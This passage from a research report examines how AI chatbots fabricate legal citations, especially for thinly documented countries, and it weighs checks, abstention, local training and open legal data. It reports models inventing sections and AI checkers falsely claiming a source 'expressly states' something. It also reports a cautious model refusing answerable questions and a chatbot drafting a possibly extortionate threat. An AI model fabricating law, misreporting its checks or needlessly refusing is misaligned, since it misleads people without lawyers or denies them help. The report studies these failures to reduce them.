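The Thai results fit the view that fabrication comes mainly from weak models and missing search. They fit the scarcity view equally well, because it also predicts a much smaller gap once the law is online. Removing a law from the searchable collection would help tell the two apart, and the experiment on repealed law comes close to this. Muse Glimmer, which searched about 16 times per case, scored 1.51 points lower on repealed law when the index no longer contained it, while models that hardly searched lost almost nothing. Search raised Muse Glimmer's score by only about 1.6 points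 on average across all the cases, so a missing law can lower the score of a model that searches well by about as much as searching raises it.

With search, much of the gap between jurisdictions therefore probably comes from the legal collection rather than the training data. That is still an improvement, because a developer can add a missing regulation to an index without retraining the model. A model could also do well on a country's law if it can search a complete collection of dated legal texts, even if very little commentary on that law exists.

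Models would still make some mistakes even if their searches always found the right law. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models the sections of law the court had used, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers and the open-weight models in 39 to 79 percent. Models misread American law too, so these mistakes don't necessarily add to the gap between countries. They would add to it if models read less-used languages less accurately, as Thoresen and Smart's results for Icelandic suggest.

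The Thai and Luxembourg tests also used a closed collection that held only the relevant country's law. Someone in Tonga is more likely to use a chatbot that searches the open web, where foreign pages far outnumber local ones and an old version of a statute may be undated. Apparently, no published test has compared how accurately such chatbots cite the law of well-documented and poorly documented countries.

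## Checks, abstention, local training and public legal data

Even a model that searches well sometimes cites the wrong section or misreads the right one, and many people use models that answer without searching. Developers can check citations before the user sees them, have the model decline to answer when it is unsure, or train it further on local law. Governments and courts can publish the law in a form that makes checking possible. Several of these safeguards require legal texts that thinly documented countries lack.

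### Looking up the article

The simplest check is to look up every citation in a list of the country's laws and warn the user if the section isn't there. This catches invented citations and needs no AI. It would help a lot with the weakest models in the Thai test, which invented up to half of the sections they cited. It would do little for Colombian law, since only about one in 30 of the bad citations Manrique and colleagues found was nonexistent.

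Alrajeh is more optimistic, and argues that looking up each cited article in the official text would turn nearly all the fabrications in the Saudi test into warnings, at negligible cost. A plain look-up wouldn't do that, because the program that scored the test compared each article number with a correct answer prepared in advance, which nobody has when a real user asks a question. Without that answer, a look-up can reject only numbers above 43 and the repealed Article 32. Alrajeh doesn't say how many fabrications cited those numbers, but reports that the models tended to pick wrong numbers from within the law's own range, so a look-up would probably catch few of them.

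An index of subjects would do much better. Alrajeh compiled one for every article of the Saudi law, in Arabic and English. If a model cites Article 13 as the rule on sending data abroad, the index shows that the article is about telling people how their data will be used, so a reader or a second model can detect the mismatch. This would probably expose most of the errors in which a model defaulted to Article 7 or 13.

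It would work less well when the model picks an article next to the right one, because neighbouring articles often cover related subjects. Being off by one was the most common error. The index also can't catch the mistake about the 72-hour deadline. If the model cites the article on reporting data breaches, the subject matches, but that article leaves the deadline to the regulations, so someone has to read it to notice the mistake.

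Still, one lawyer could write an index of 42 articles in a few days. The Thai database, by comparison, covers 106,041 sections.

### Matching the wording

A stricter check compares the model's quotation with the official text. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one that finds the real provision closest in meaning to the quotation. The citation passes only if the law's name, the section number and the quoted words all match. This catches a correct quotation with the wrong section number, which an existence check would miss.

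Exact matching can also reject good quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a dataset on Canadian law, reports that a model often joined the opening words of a section to one of its subparagraphs and skipped the text in between, as lawyers also do when they quote statutes. *GRACE* therefore accepted a quotation if every fragment appeared word for word in the act, and discarded questions whose citations contained fragments it couldn't find.

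Nguyen and colleagues check answers about Vietnamese labour law with two simple rules. The cited article must be among those the search returned, and the answer must not ignore words in that article such as *phải* ("must") or *ngoại trừ* ("except"). A native speaker could write a similar word list for almost any language. When a claim breaks the second rule, the system only detects the problem and leaves the claim as it is, because rewriting it could introduce a new distortion.

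None of these checks shows that the law applies to the case. In a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, the 30-day deadline for a federal appeal would pass all of them, even though the correct deadline is 60 days.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Finding the remaining errors requires reading the source. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI does this on 1,000 passages from briefs filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. They put errors into half of the passages and added 300 case summaries, most of them false, written by older models. Each checker could search the web and CourtListener, the free archive of court opinions. The table gives results on the 390 items they kept for testing.

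| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases found | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotations found | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated content found | 83% | 66% |
| **All errors found (recall)** | **84.4%** | **62.8%** |
| **Warnings that were right (precision)** | **40.8%** | **76.1%** |
| **F1** | **55.0%** | **68.8%** |

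GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors but got an F1 score of only 55.0 percent, because F1 also takes false alarms into account:

F1 = (2 × 0.408 × 0.844) / (0.408 + 0.844) ≈ 0.55

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 gave about 207 warnings, of which 84 were right and 123 were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 83, of which 63 were right. A clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude, while a lawyer who needs to catch as many errors as possible might accept GPT-5's false alarms. On real briefs with fewer errors than these passages, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings from either model. Both models are now several versions old, so current ones may do better.

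Checking this way is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per passage, although a typical passage had only two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of passages. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. But searching helped, since GPT-5 found only 58 percent of the errors without it.

An AI checker can also fabricate its own evidence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that in about two-thirds of the errors that models missed, they falsely claimed that the cited page "expressly states" or "directly supports" something. When GPT-5 missed an error in a hard case that included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92 percent of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught the missing quotations, so it makes sense to have simple software look for the quotation and leave the model to judge whether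 the passage supports the claim.

Models are fairly good at that judgment when they have the full text. *When Citations Mislead?* reports up to 97 percent accuracy on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The models still accepted some unsupported claims, and they were worse at spotting claims that an opinion never addresses than claims it contradicts. When a model has only partly learned a statute, many of its mistakes would be of the harder kind to spot, such as a deadline the statute doesn't set.

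### When the database is incomplete

When a checker can't find a source, the source may be invented or merely missing from the database. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's look-up didn't recognize. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 11 percent. The stronger models searched elsewhere before classifying a citation. For example, GPT-5 confirmed an unpublished 2006 ruling by finding another court document that cited it.

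Missing data also partly explains the poor results on page numbers. The official page numbers of American opinions come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

About 10 percent of the citations in the American briefs were missing from CourtListener. In a country that publishes few of its judgments, the share would be far higher, so a failed look-up would be much weaker evidence that a citation was invented. The table shows how often a citation that isn't found would be an invented one, assuming that 5 of every 100 citations are invented.

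| Share of real sources in the database | Real citations not found | Invented citations not found | Chance that a missing source is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 5 | 84% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 30% | 66.5 | 5 | 7% |

With the database that is 30 percent complete, 93 percent of the warnings would be about real sources, and users would soon learn to ignore them. A tool for the public could instead report that it can't tell whether a source is real, much as the Thai count leaves out citations that can't be settled from its database. Users would then have to check by hand, which is hardest in the countries where the tool would most often give that result.

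Statutes are a better place to start than judgments. Even a government with little money can list the Acts its parliament has passed, and a complete list lets a checker reject an invented Act with confidence.

### Stated confidence

If models gave low confidence scores when they were guessing, users would need to check only those answers. Alrajeh had the models state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The average was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. A filter that hid every answer below 0.8 would have let 91 percent of the fabrications through, and a cut-off high enough to stop most of them would also have hidden many correct answers.

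The confidence score a model outputs with its answer is also different from the internal probabilities in the mathematical argument about guessing. The probabilities a model assigns to words can be close to calibrated even when it writes "0.9" after nearly every answer.

A pilot experiment in *Commit or Abstain?* found slightly more use for a model's stated confidence. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,000 questions about American case law. When it picked a holding although none was correct, its stated confidence also averaged 0.91. However, discarding answers below 0.90 removed about as many of these mistakes as getting a second opinion from another model. Confidence may therefore be useful with the right cut-off, but finding it takes a set of questions with known answers, which few small countries have.

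### Asking again, and asking other models

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that its answers don't state. Curran and colleagues put each question to each model ten times and counted how many replies matched word for word. The more often the most common reply appeared, the less likely it was to contain a fabrication. The rank correlation was −0.89 for fabrications of any size and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

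These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they compare average fabrication rates across ten groups of answers, from those where no two replies matched to those where all ten did. They don't show how well repetition identifies which individual answers are fabricated. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was −0.60, which is not statistically significant. Word-for-word matching also counts harmless rephrasing as disagreement, so comparing only the cited sections might work better. The method costs ten times as much as asking once, though that may be acceptable for a question about losing one's home.

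Asking a model the same question repeatedly can warn of an error without correcting it. Article 29 of the Saudi law covers sending data abroad. Suppose a model is asked ten times which article does this, and it gives Article 28 four times, Article 29 three times and Article 30 three times. The varying answers are a warning, but the most common one is wrong. If the model has firmly learned the wrong number, all ten answers will agree and there will be no warning.

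Asking different models doesn't necessarily help either, because they make many of the same mistakes. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, though some agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options. When Manrique and colleagues took a majority vote of all 15 models, it scored 0.843 out of 1, while the best single model scored 0.905.

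The 15 models were right about 75 percent of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98 percent of the questions. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting doesn't identify which one. Some of the shared mistakes had simple causes, such as a prompt that left out the document in question or a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned. Others came from attractive wrong options.

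If a model is guessing among several section numbers in a thinly documented law, its repeated answers should vary, which would be a useful warning. But models might also all fall back on the same better-known rule from another country, and their wrong answers would then agree. Apparently, nobody has tested whether repetition detects errors better or worse when less has been written about a law.

### Declining to answer

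The trap questions about the Saudi law showed that a model may not abstain even when allowed to. *Commit or Abstain?*, from October 2026, reports a larger test of this behaviour. Each question contains a passage from an American court opinion that cites a case, and the model must pick that case's holding from five statements. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the test replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right reply was "none of these".

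The study compares ordinary language models with *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Declined when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
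| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev looks the safest, but it refused to help with about a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer. When the right holding was available, it also picked a wrong one slightly more often than Gemini did. The published rates imply the totals in the first row below. The second row applies the same rates to a hypothetical country where the right authority is missing 80 percent of the time.

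| Right authority missing | Wrong citations per 1,000 questions | Needless refusals per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (as tested) | Jev 181, Gemini 187 | Jev 180, Gemini 29 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | Jev 266, Gemini 322 | Jev 52, Gemini 8 |

On the questions as tested, Jev's caution avoids only 6 wrong citations and adds 151 refusals, which is a poor trade-off. In the hypothetical country, it avoids 56 wrong citations and adds 44 refusals. Caution is therefore more useful where the model or its database lacks more of the law, assuming the models behave the same way there. That is a large assumption, since the study covers only American case law in English.

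Combining two models worked better than relying on the more cautious one. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of questions. Needless referrals to a human reviewer rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent, or about one extra referral for each wrong citation avoided. Using the second model added about 1 percent to the price. Disagreement between models can still show which answers to check, even though the Colombian vote failed to find the right answer.

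How often to refer questions to a person depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary referral. If it is ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs of models is to refer more than half of the questions, which keeps wrong citations to about 2 percent or less. This may suit a law firm, but for someone without a lawyer, a referral may mean getting no answer.

A model could also answer but leave out only the part in which it has low confidence. For example, a tenant who gets the correct deadline may not need the section number. None of these studies tests such partial answers.

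### Training a model on local law

Several groups have further trained open-weight models on Thai or legal text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine of these models with their base models or, for the last four in the table, with a closely related model. The table shows how the score out of 10 changed and how many searches each model made per case.

| Further-trained model | Compared with | Change from memory | Change with search | Searches per case |
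|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.83 | 2.9 → 4.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | −0.35 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | 17.6 → 16.6 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.58 | 2.9 → 0 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.63 | 10.3 → 16.1 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.58 | 0 → 0.4 |
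| Pathumma 8B Think | Qwen3-8B | +0.54 | +0.50 | 0 → 2.8 |
| THaLLE 0.2 8B | Qwen3-8B | +0.01 | +0.14 | 0 → 0 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | Qwen3-8B | −0.22 | −0.09 | 0 → 0 |

Only three of the nine gained at least half a point from memory. One of those, the smaller SEA-LION model, still cited almost none of the sections the courts relied on, but only 24 percent of its citations were nonexistent, compared with 44 percent for the model it came from. So further training can reduce invented citations without teaching a model which section applies.

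Local training can also do harm. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which was trained on Thai legal text, stopped using the search tool. With the tool available, it invented 19.4 percent of the sections it cited, while the model it came from invented 6.7 percent. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, by contrast, searched more than before and applied the results better, although its knowledge of Thai law did not improve.

These results don't rule out local training. All the models ran with the same prompt and their default settings, and some might do better with a prompt closer to their training. The comparison also doesn't show how much Thai law each group's training text contained. But a rule that appears once in a statute book would appear only once in that text too, unless someone writes more about it, which may be why training on the law itself adds so little.

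Training seems better at changing how a model behaves than at adding facts. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B learned to imitate Jev's probabilities in about 90 minutes on one workstation. Its accuracy rose from 44 to 64 percent, and the share of questions it declined despite there being a correct answer fell from 58 to 25 percent. But when none of the holdings was correct, it wrongly picked one 31 percent of the time, up from 22 percent before training and about the same as Jev. A country with little money might get more from training a search model in its own language, as the developers of the Tajik search model did, than from trying to make a chatbot memorize its statutes.

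### Publishing the law

Citation checks and search tools both need a complete, current collection of the law. American court opinions aren't subject to copyright, but the federal courts' PACER system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where the Federation of Law Societies maintains CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001. One Canadian tribunal noted that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

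Legal information institutes provide free access to the law of many smaller countries. PacLII publishes statutes and judgments from Pacific island states, and AfricanLII supports national collections in Africa. These institutes generally depend on universities, grants or foreign aid, because a country with a few dozen lawyers can't fund a national database from their membership fees.

A free legal website may still bar AI tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow automated agents, so open-source citation checkers can't use it. A small site may have good reasons for restricting software, such as the cost of handling the traffic or the privacy of people named in judgments. Offering statutes alone as a bulk download would avoid the privacy problem and most of the traffic.

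The absence of copyright also doesn't guarantee access. Thai copyright law excludes government documents, so anyone may copy the statutes. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues have not released the database of dated statutes they used, or the search tool built on it. Most of the value of such a database comes from collecting every amendment and recording when it took effect. If only companies do that work, a free chatbot may have to rely on worse texts than a paid one.

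Governments could make the law much easier to check by publishing information that statute books often lack, such as a list of every law in force, the dates of each version, and links from each section to the regulations made under it. Those links would let a checker find the 72-hour deadline in the Saudi regulations. Courts could also number the paragraphs of their judgments, as Canadian courts do, so that a precise citation doesn't depend on a commercial publisher's page numbers. Apparently, no study has measured how much fabrication falls after a country puts its law online.

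### Local benchmarks

A benchmark for a country's law lets people choose a model, set a confidence cut-off and see whether a new version has become worse, though it doesn't directly prevent errors. It can also draw developers' attention to law they would otherwise never test. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 legal benchmarks in which only six covered Latin America, all on Brazilian law in Portuguese.

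Their own benchmark shows that a university can build one in months. Students wrote 415 of the questions in five workshops between November 2025 and March 2026, and the project's legal team and students working alone wrote another 669. Three specialists reviewed the questions. The team rejected only 42 but edited 93 percent of those it kept. One answer option still contained an obvious mistake, "thirty percent (10%)". Alrajeh showed that a much smaller benchmark, with 120 questions, can also be useful.

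Publishing the questions lets others check them but also lets developers train models on them. The Thai team therefore published 498 cases similar to the 500 secret ones, and holds the other 672 in reserve in case the secret ones leak. A model that does much better on the public cases than on the secret ones has probably trained on the public ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 13 models this way, and each model's scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10.

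A benchmark also goes out of date as the law changes. Two years after the same team built an earlier test of Thai law, 2.3 percent of the test's citations pointed to outdated text, including the section on the minimum age for marriage. A model that gave the current rule could then be marked wrong. None of the 53 legal benchmarks in the team's audit grades whether a model used the correct version of the law. A country that builds its own test should therefore date every question and pay someone to keep the answers current.

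## Who bears the errors, and whether imperfect help is better than none

Most of these safeguards need a person with the time and knowledge to use them. A law firm can look up every citation a chatbot gives it, while someone who has never read a statute will probably act on the answer without checking it. The harm from a given fabrication rate therefore depends on who is asking and what they would have done without the chatbot.

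### Who asks a chatbot about the law

About one in six people in the United Kingdom who had a legal dispute in the previous two years used a chatbot for help with it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. The charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, and 233 of the 1,428 who had had a dispute had used a chatbot. The share was 26 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64.

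Seventy-seven of these users shared their conversations, which were often about everyday problems such as faulty goods, rent deposits and dismissals. Many wanted more than a statement of the law. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language", and another wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff.

Only 6 percent of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But only 34 percent of them had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 45 percent of the others. The survey can't show whether chatbots discouraged some people from seeing a solicitor or whether people who couldn't afford one turned to a chatbot. Chatbot users were also more likely to be young, male and employed. Since the participants came from an online panel, the survey missed people without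 internet access.

Many more people need help than this. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, reports in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that about 32 percent of adults there who have a legal problem get no professional support. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year have at least one party without a lawyer.

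Lawyers are even scarcer in many poorer countries. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* reports that Bangladesh has about 40,000 lawyers for more than 165 million people, or one for every 4,100. Migrants may not know where to find help. Casalis, Hangartner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,707 refugees and asylum seekers in Greece and found that nearly half did not know how to seek help after experiencing violence.

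These figures measure the need for legal help, not the use of chatbots to get it. No published survey appears to count how many people in poorer countries, or how many migrants, take legal questions to a free chatbot. Alrajeh says, plausibly, that people in the Gulf mostly rely on free and open-weight models, but gives no numbers.

Records from US federal courts give indirect evidence of AI use. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases and found that plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3 percent of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards. The share had been almost flat for years before the release. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the rise was small in fields where representation is cheap or easy to find. In social security appeals, where representatives work for capped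 fees, the share of plaintiffs without one fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent. This suggests people mostly turn to AI when they can't get affordable human help, although neither study had data on who had used a chatbot.

The poorest plaintiffs don't seem to account for most of the increase. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42 to 36 percent. Total self-represented filings rose by 55 percent, so the number with a waiver probably rose by about 30 percent and the number without one by about 70 percent.

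### How disadvantages multiply

Suppose that a chatbot is wrong in 10 percent of its answers about a large country's law and 40 percent of its answers about a small country's. People in the large country catch half of the errors, perhaps because the statutes are online and a free advice line is open. In the small country they catch a fifth. The share of answers that mislead someone is

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

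which gives 5 percent in the large country and 32 percent in the small one. A fourfold gap in accuracy has become a gap of more than sixfold.

The gap grows again if errors are harder to undo in the small country. If an appeal or a duty lawyer could repair half of the uncaught errors in the large country but only a tenth in the small one, lasting harm would follow 2.5 percent of answers in the large country and 28.8 percent in the small one, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. The small country would have to catch seven-eighths of all its errors to bring its uncaught errors down to the large country's 5 percent.

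The numbers are invented, but the assumption that people in the small country catch fewer errors is reasonable, because they may have no online statutes to check an answer against and few lawyers to ask. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that lay people often don't verify what a chatbot tells them, or verify it by asking another chatbot. Asking another chatbot helps little because models share many mistakes, as the Colombian tests showed. Some errors may be easier to catch in a small place, though, since a village paralegal who knows the local land rules might spot a foreign rule at once.

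The way people phrase their questions can also raise the error rate. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because a lawyer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. Even Curran and colleagues tidied up the forum posts they used, so real users might see higher error rates than the study found.

Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from *LEXam*, either by putting a typing error in every second, third or fourth word or by surrounding the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse on the altered questions, and their ranking changed. This is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would cope, because the test was small, the models are old, and few people make a mistake in every second word.

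Missing facts are probably a bigger danger than typing errors. A tenant may not mention that her landlord's notice came by text message, because she doesn't know that this could make it invalid. Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in omitted details 41 percent of the time, and another study in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at abstaining. They conclude that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. That is possible, but they have not measured this with real users over time. A model that asked good follow-up questions would narrow the gap.

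### Three standards of fairness

People who call unequal error rates unfair may be applying different standards. Some may want the model to be wrong equally often for everyone. Others may want everyone to be better off with the model than with the help they would otherwise have, or may want to put the people who are worst off first. They can therefore favor different policies even when they agree on the facts.

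Suppose tenants facing eviction need to know the deadline for replying to the court. Everyone who has the chatbot asks it and follows its answer. The table shows the percentage of tenants who act on the right date under five policies.

| Policy (hypothetical) | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70% | 30% |
| Release the chatbot in both countries | 90% | 60% |
| Release it only in the large country | 90% | 30% |
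| Release a weaker model in both | 60% | 60% |
| Move part of the budget to the small country's law | 78% | 70% |

Releasing the chatbot in both countries would violate the standard of *equal error rates*, because it would be wrong for 10 percent of tenants in one and 40 percent in the other. Only the weaker model meets the standard. But that model leaves tenants in the large country worse off than if they had no chatbot, and it does no more for tenants in the small country than the better model would. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of objection to equality the levelling-down objection. A provider could also avoid unequal answers by withdrawing from the small country, but the share of tenants there who get the date right would then stay at 30 percent.

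Under the standard of *improvement*, releasing the chatbot in both countries is fine, since tenants in each do better on average than before. Moving part of the budget is fine too, and the standard gives no reason to prefer either option. The average also doesn't show who ends up worse off. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to what people already knew, then out of every 100 tenants in the small country, 42 who would have got the date wrong now get it right, and 12 who would have got it right now get it wrong. The average improves by 30 points, but those 12 have a good reason to complain.

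Giving *priority to the worst off* favours moving the budget, because 70 percent is the best result the small country gets under any policy. But with 100 tenants in each country, 148 get the date right in total, two fewer than if the provider released its best chatbot in both. The priority doesn't have to be absolute to justify this. Moving the budget helps ten more tenants in the small country and twelve fewer in the large one, so it is better whenever a correct answer in the small country counts for more than 1.2 times as much as one in the large country.

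Requiring equal error rates therefore seems a poor way to decide whether people may use a chatbot, since it can mean taking help away from those who have least. Comparing error rates is still useful, because a large difference shows a provider where its model needs work. The Legal Services Board's *AI in Legal Services* (2026) lists a similar conflict, between allowing differences in quality and preventing unfair or harmful outcomes, among trade-offs that consumers can't resolve themselves.

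### The case for imperfect help

In Uganda, more than 75 percent of people who used digital financial services, such as mobile money, had at least one problem with them in the previous year, and most never took action or got their complaint resolved. *Testing an AI-Powered Consumer Protection Tool to Improve Redress*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that a legal aid programme with human caseworkers significantly improved the resolution of complaints there, but cost too much to expand. Many of the complaints were recurring and had known solutions. If a chatbot could deal with those, the caseworkers would have time for the rest.

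Automated answers can be cheap, at about 2 cents a case for one model in the Thai test. A chatbot is also available at night and in districts without a lawyer. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* adds that anonymity matters in Bangladesh, where legal problems often carry social shame. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, points out that help can start earlier, with recognizing that a problem is legal and that something can be done about it. A model can provide this help even if it gets the section number wrong.

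Cohen-Sasson notes that if the number of self-represented plaintiffs grows and their success rate stays the same, more of them will win. The 55 percent rise in filings would then eventually produce about 55 percent more winners. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can have value even for someone who loses.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes the largest field trial outside rich countries, a randomised experiment with 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts. Their assistant, JudgeGPT, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search 128,292 court rulings and 943 laws. Judges who had JudgeGPT and took six 90-minute classes resolved 1,848 more cases per district each year. An old model with a good collection of local law was evidently useful in a country with far less legal text online than the United States. But the trial didn't test the public, and a trained judge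 can recognize an irrelevant section. The number of cases resolved also doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

Trials with the public have started more recently. IPA and its partners are building WakiliBot, which will advise Ugandans on financial complaints in English and local languages, by web, text message and voice. They will compare its answers with standards written by lawyers, and its costs with those of human legal aid. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a Kenyan pilot in *Building Institutions in Your Pocket*. The pilot gives an AI legal information tool to community paralegals and chiefs, who settle many land disputes outside court. Neither project has results yet. IPA expects its own in 2027.

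### The case against confident false law

Opponents reply that a false answer can be worse than none, because someone given a precise date and section number has less reason to ask anyone else.

The American court records offer some support. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints as probably AI-written if they had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words that chatbots often use. In two categories of federal case, the flagged complaints contained 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words than others from the same period. But courts dismissed 61 percent of the flagged complaints, compared with 54 percent of the others. The flagged complaints were no more likely to succeed, although only 47 of these cases had ended in a clear judgment for either side, and plaintiffs had won about three.

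This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to need a chatbot because no lawyer would take them on, and many of them might not have sued at all without AI. The style test also misses anyone who rewrote the chatbot's text. The results count against the idea that more citations make a stronger case, but they don't show how the same plaintiffs would have fared without AI.

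Escher and colleagues took 65 cases in which American courts had ruled on whether someone without a licence had practised law, turned the facts into conversations, and tried them on 23 chatbots. Of 26,910 replies, 58 percent gave legal advice, meaning they applied the law to the user's own situation. The share was higher in newer models. About 81 percent of replies suggested consulting a lawyer or another source of help, but only 39 percent of one current OpenAI model's replies did.

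Four lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each. They found some inaccurate law, including a recommendation to submit a document that doesn't exist, but they were more troubled by what the chatbots failed to ask. Chatbots told homeowners how to stop a foreclosure sale without finding out whether they could afford to keep the house. One chatbot also drafted a threat that, according to the reviewer, a lawyer could not make and that might count as extortion. Another asked an immigrant about visa violations and arrests, although no duty of confidentiality protected the answers. A model that never fabricated law could still make dangerous mistakes like these.

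However, the lawyers were comparing the chatbots with a competent lawyer, and many users will never have one. Escher and colleagues write that it is not enough to assert that chatbots are better than nothing, which is fair, but their study doesn't show that chatbots are worse than nothing. It covers only American law and forty reviewed conversations.

The most important factor may be how often false confidence stops people from looking further. The British survey is mildly reassuring, since so few people relied on a chatbot alone. But Britain has free advice services, and people in many small or poor countries have few other sources of advice. For now, any judgment about whether chatbots help or harm them rests on guesses about behaviour. Even in the UK, where Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in use or development across the justice system, the review found no study of what happened to the people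 whose cases these tools affected.

### What court cases reveal

Court records show some of the errors that reach a judge. Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of hallucinations in legal proceedings held 2,199 cases on 16 October 2026, according to Escher and colleagues. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries that month, whereas in February 2025 he knew of two or three UK cases. Employment tribunals account for 24 percent of his entries and the High Court for 17 percent. People representing themselves account for 64 percent, lawyers account for 18 percent, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

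Lee includes suspected and disputed cases along with confirmed ones, and warns that the figures don't establish which group makes more mistakes. Self-represented people may appear more often because more of them use chatbots, or because opposing lawyers check what they file. Breaking Charlotin's total down by country wouldn't give fabrication rates either.

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
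| Court documents drafted with AI | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 5% | 30% |
| Share of those that the court notices | 60% | 10% |
| Share of those in a published decision | 90% | 20% |
| **Cases in the database** | **270** | **6** |

The small country's documents are six times as likely to contain a false citation, but the large country has 45 times as many recorded cases. Poor publication of the law could cause both the small country's high fabrication rate and its low number of recorded cases. Databases of these cases also leave out everyone who never reaches court, such as a tenant who moved out because a chatbot told her she had no defence.

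Sometimes the errors affect people who may never have used a chatbot. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) describes a disciplinary hearing against three employees of Matjhabeng, a South African municipality. The employees argued that all but one of the authorities the chairperson cited in a ruling either did not exist or did not support it. In July 2026 the Labour Court agreed that several could not be verified and halted the hearing until it could review the chairperson's rulings. The judge did not find that the chairperson had used AI, but said that if an AI assistant had produced the citations, the ruling "cannot stand".

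The municipality replied that the legal principles in the ruling were still sound, but the court disagreed. India's Supreme Court ruled similarly the same month, holding that reliance on hallucinated material justifies setting a judgment aside. These decisions protect people only if somebody notices the problem. The Matjhabeng employees did, but a worker without access to case law might have accepted the ruling.

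### What providers owe their users

A provider that offers legal answers in a jurisdiction should know how often its answers are wrong there. It can't learn this from an overall accuracy figure. Suppose 97 percent of the questions a chatbot receives concern England and 3 percent concern Northern Ireland. If it answers 95 percent of the questions about England correctly but only 60 percent of those about Northern Ireland, its overall accuracy is still about 94 percent. Providers could publish results for each jurisdiction, or at least say which ones they haven't tested.

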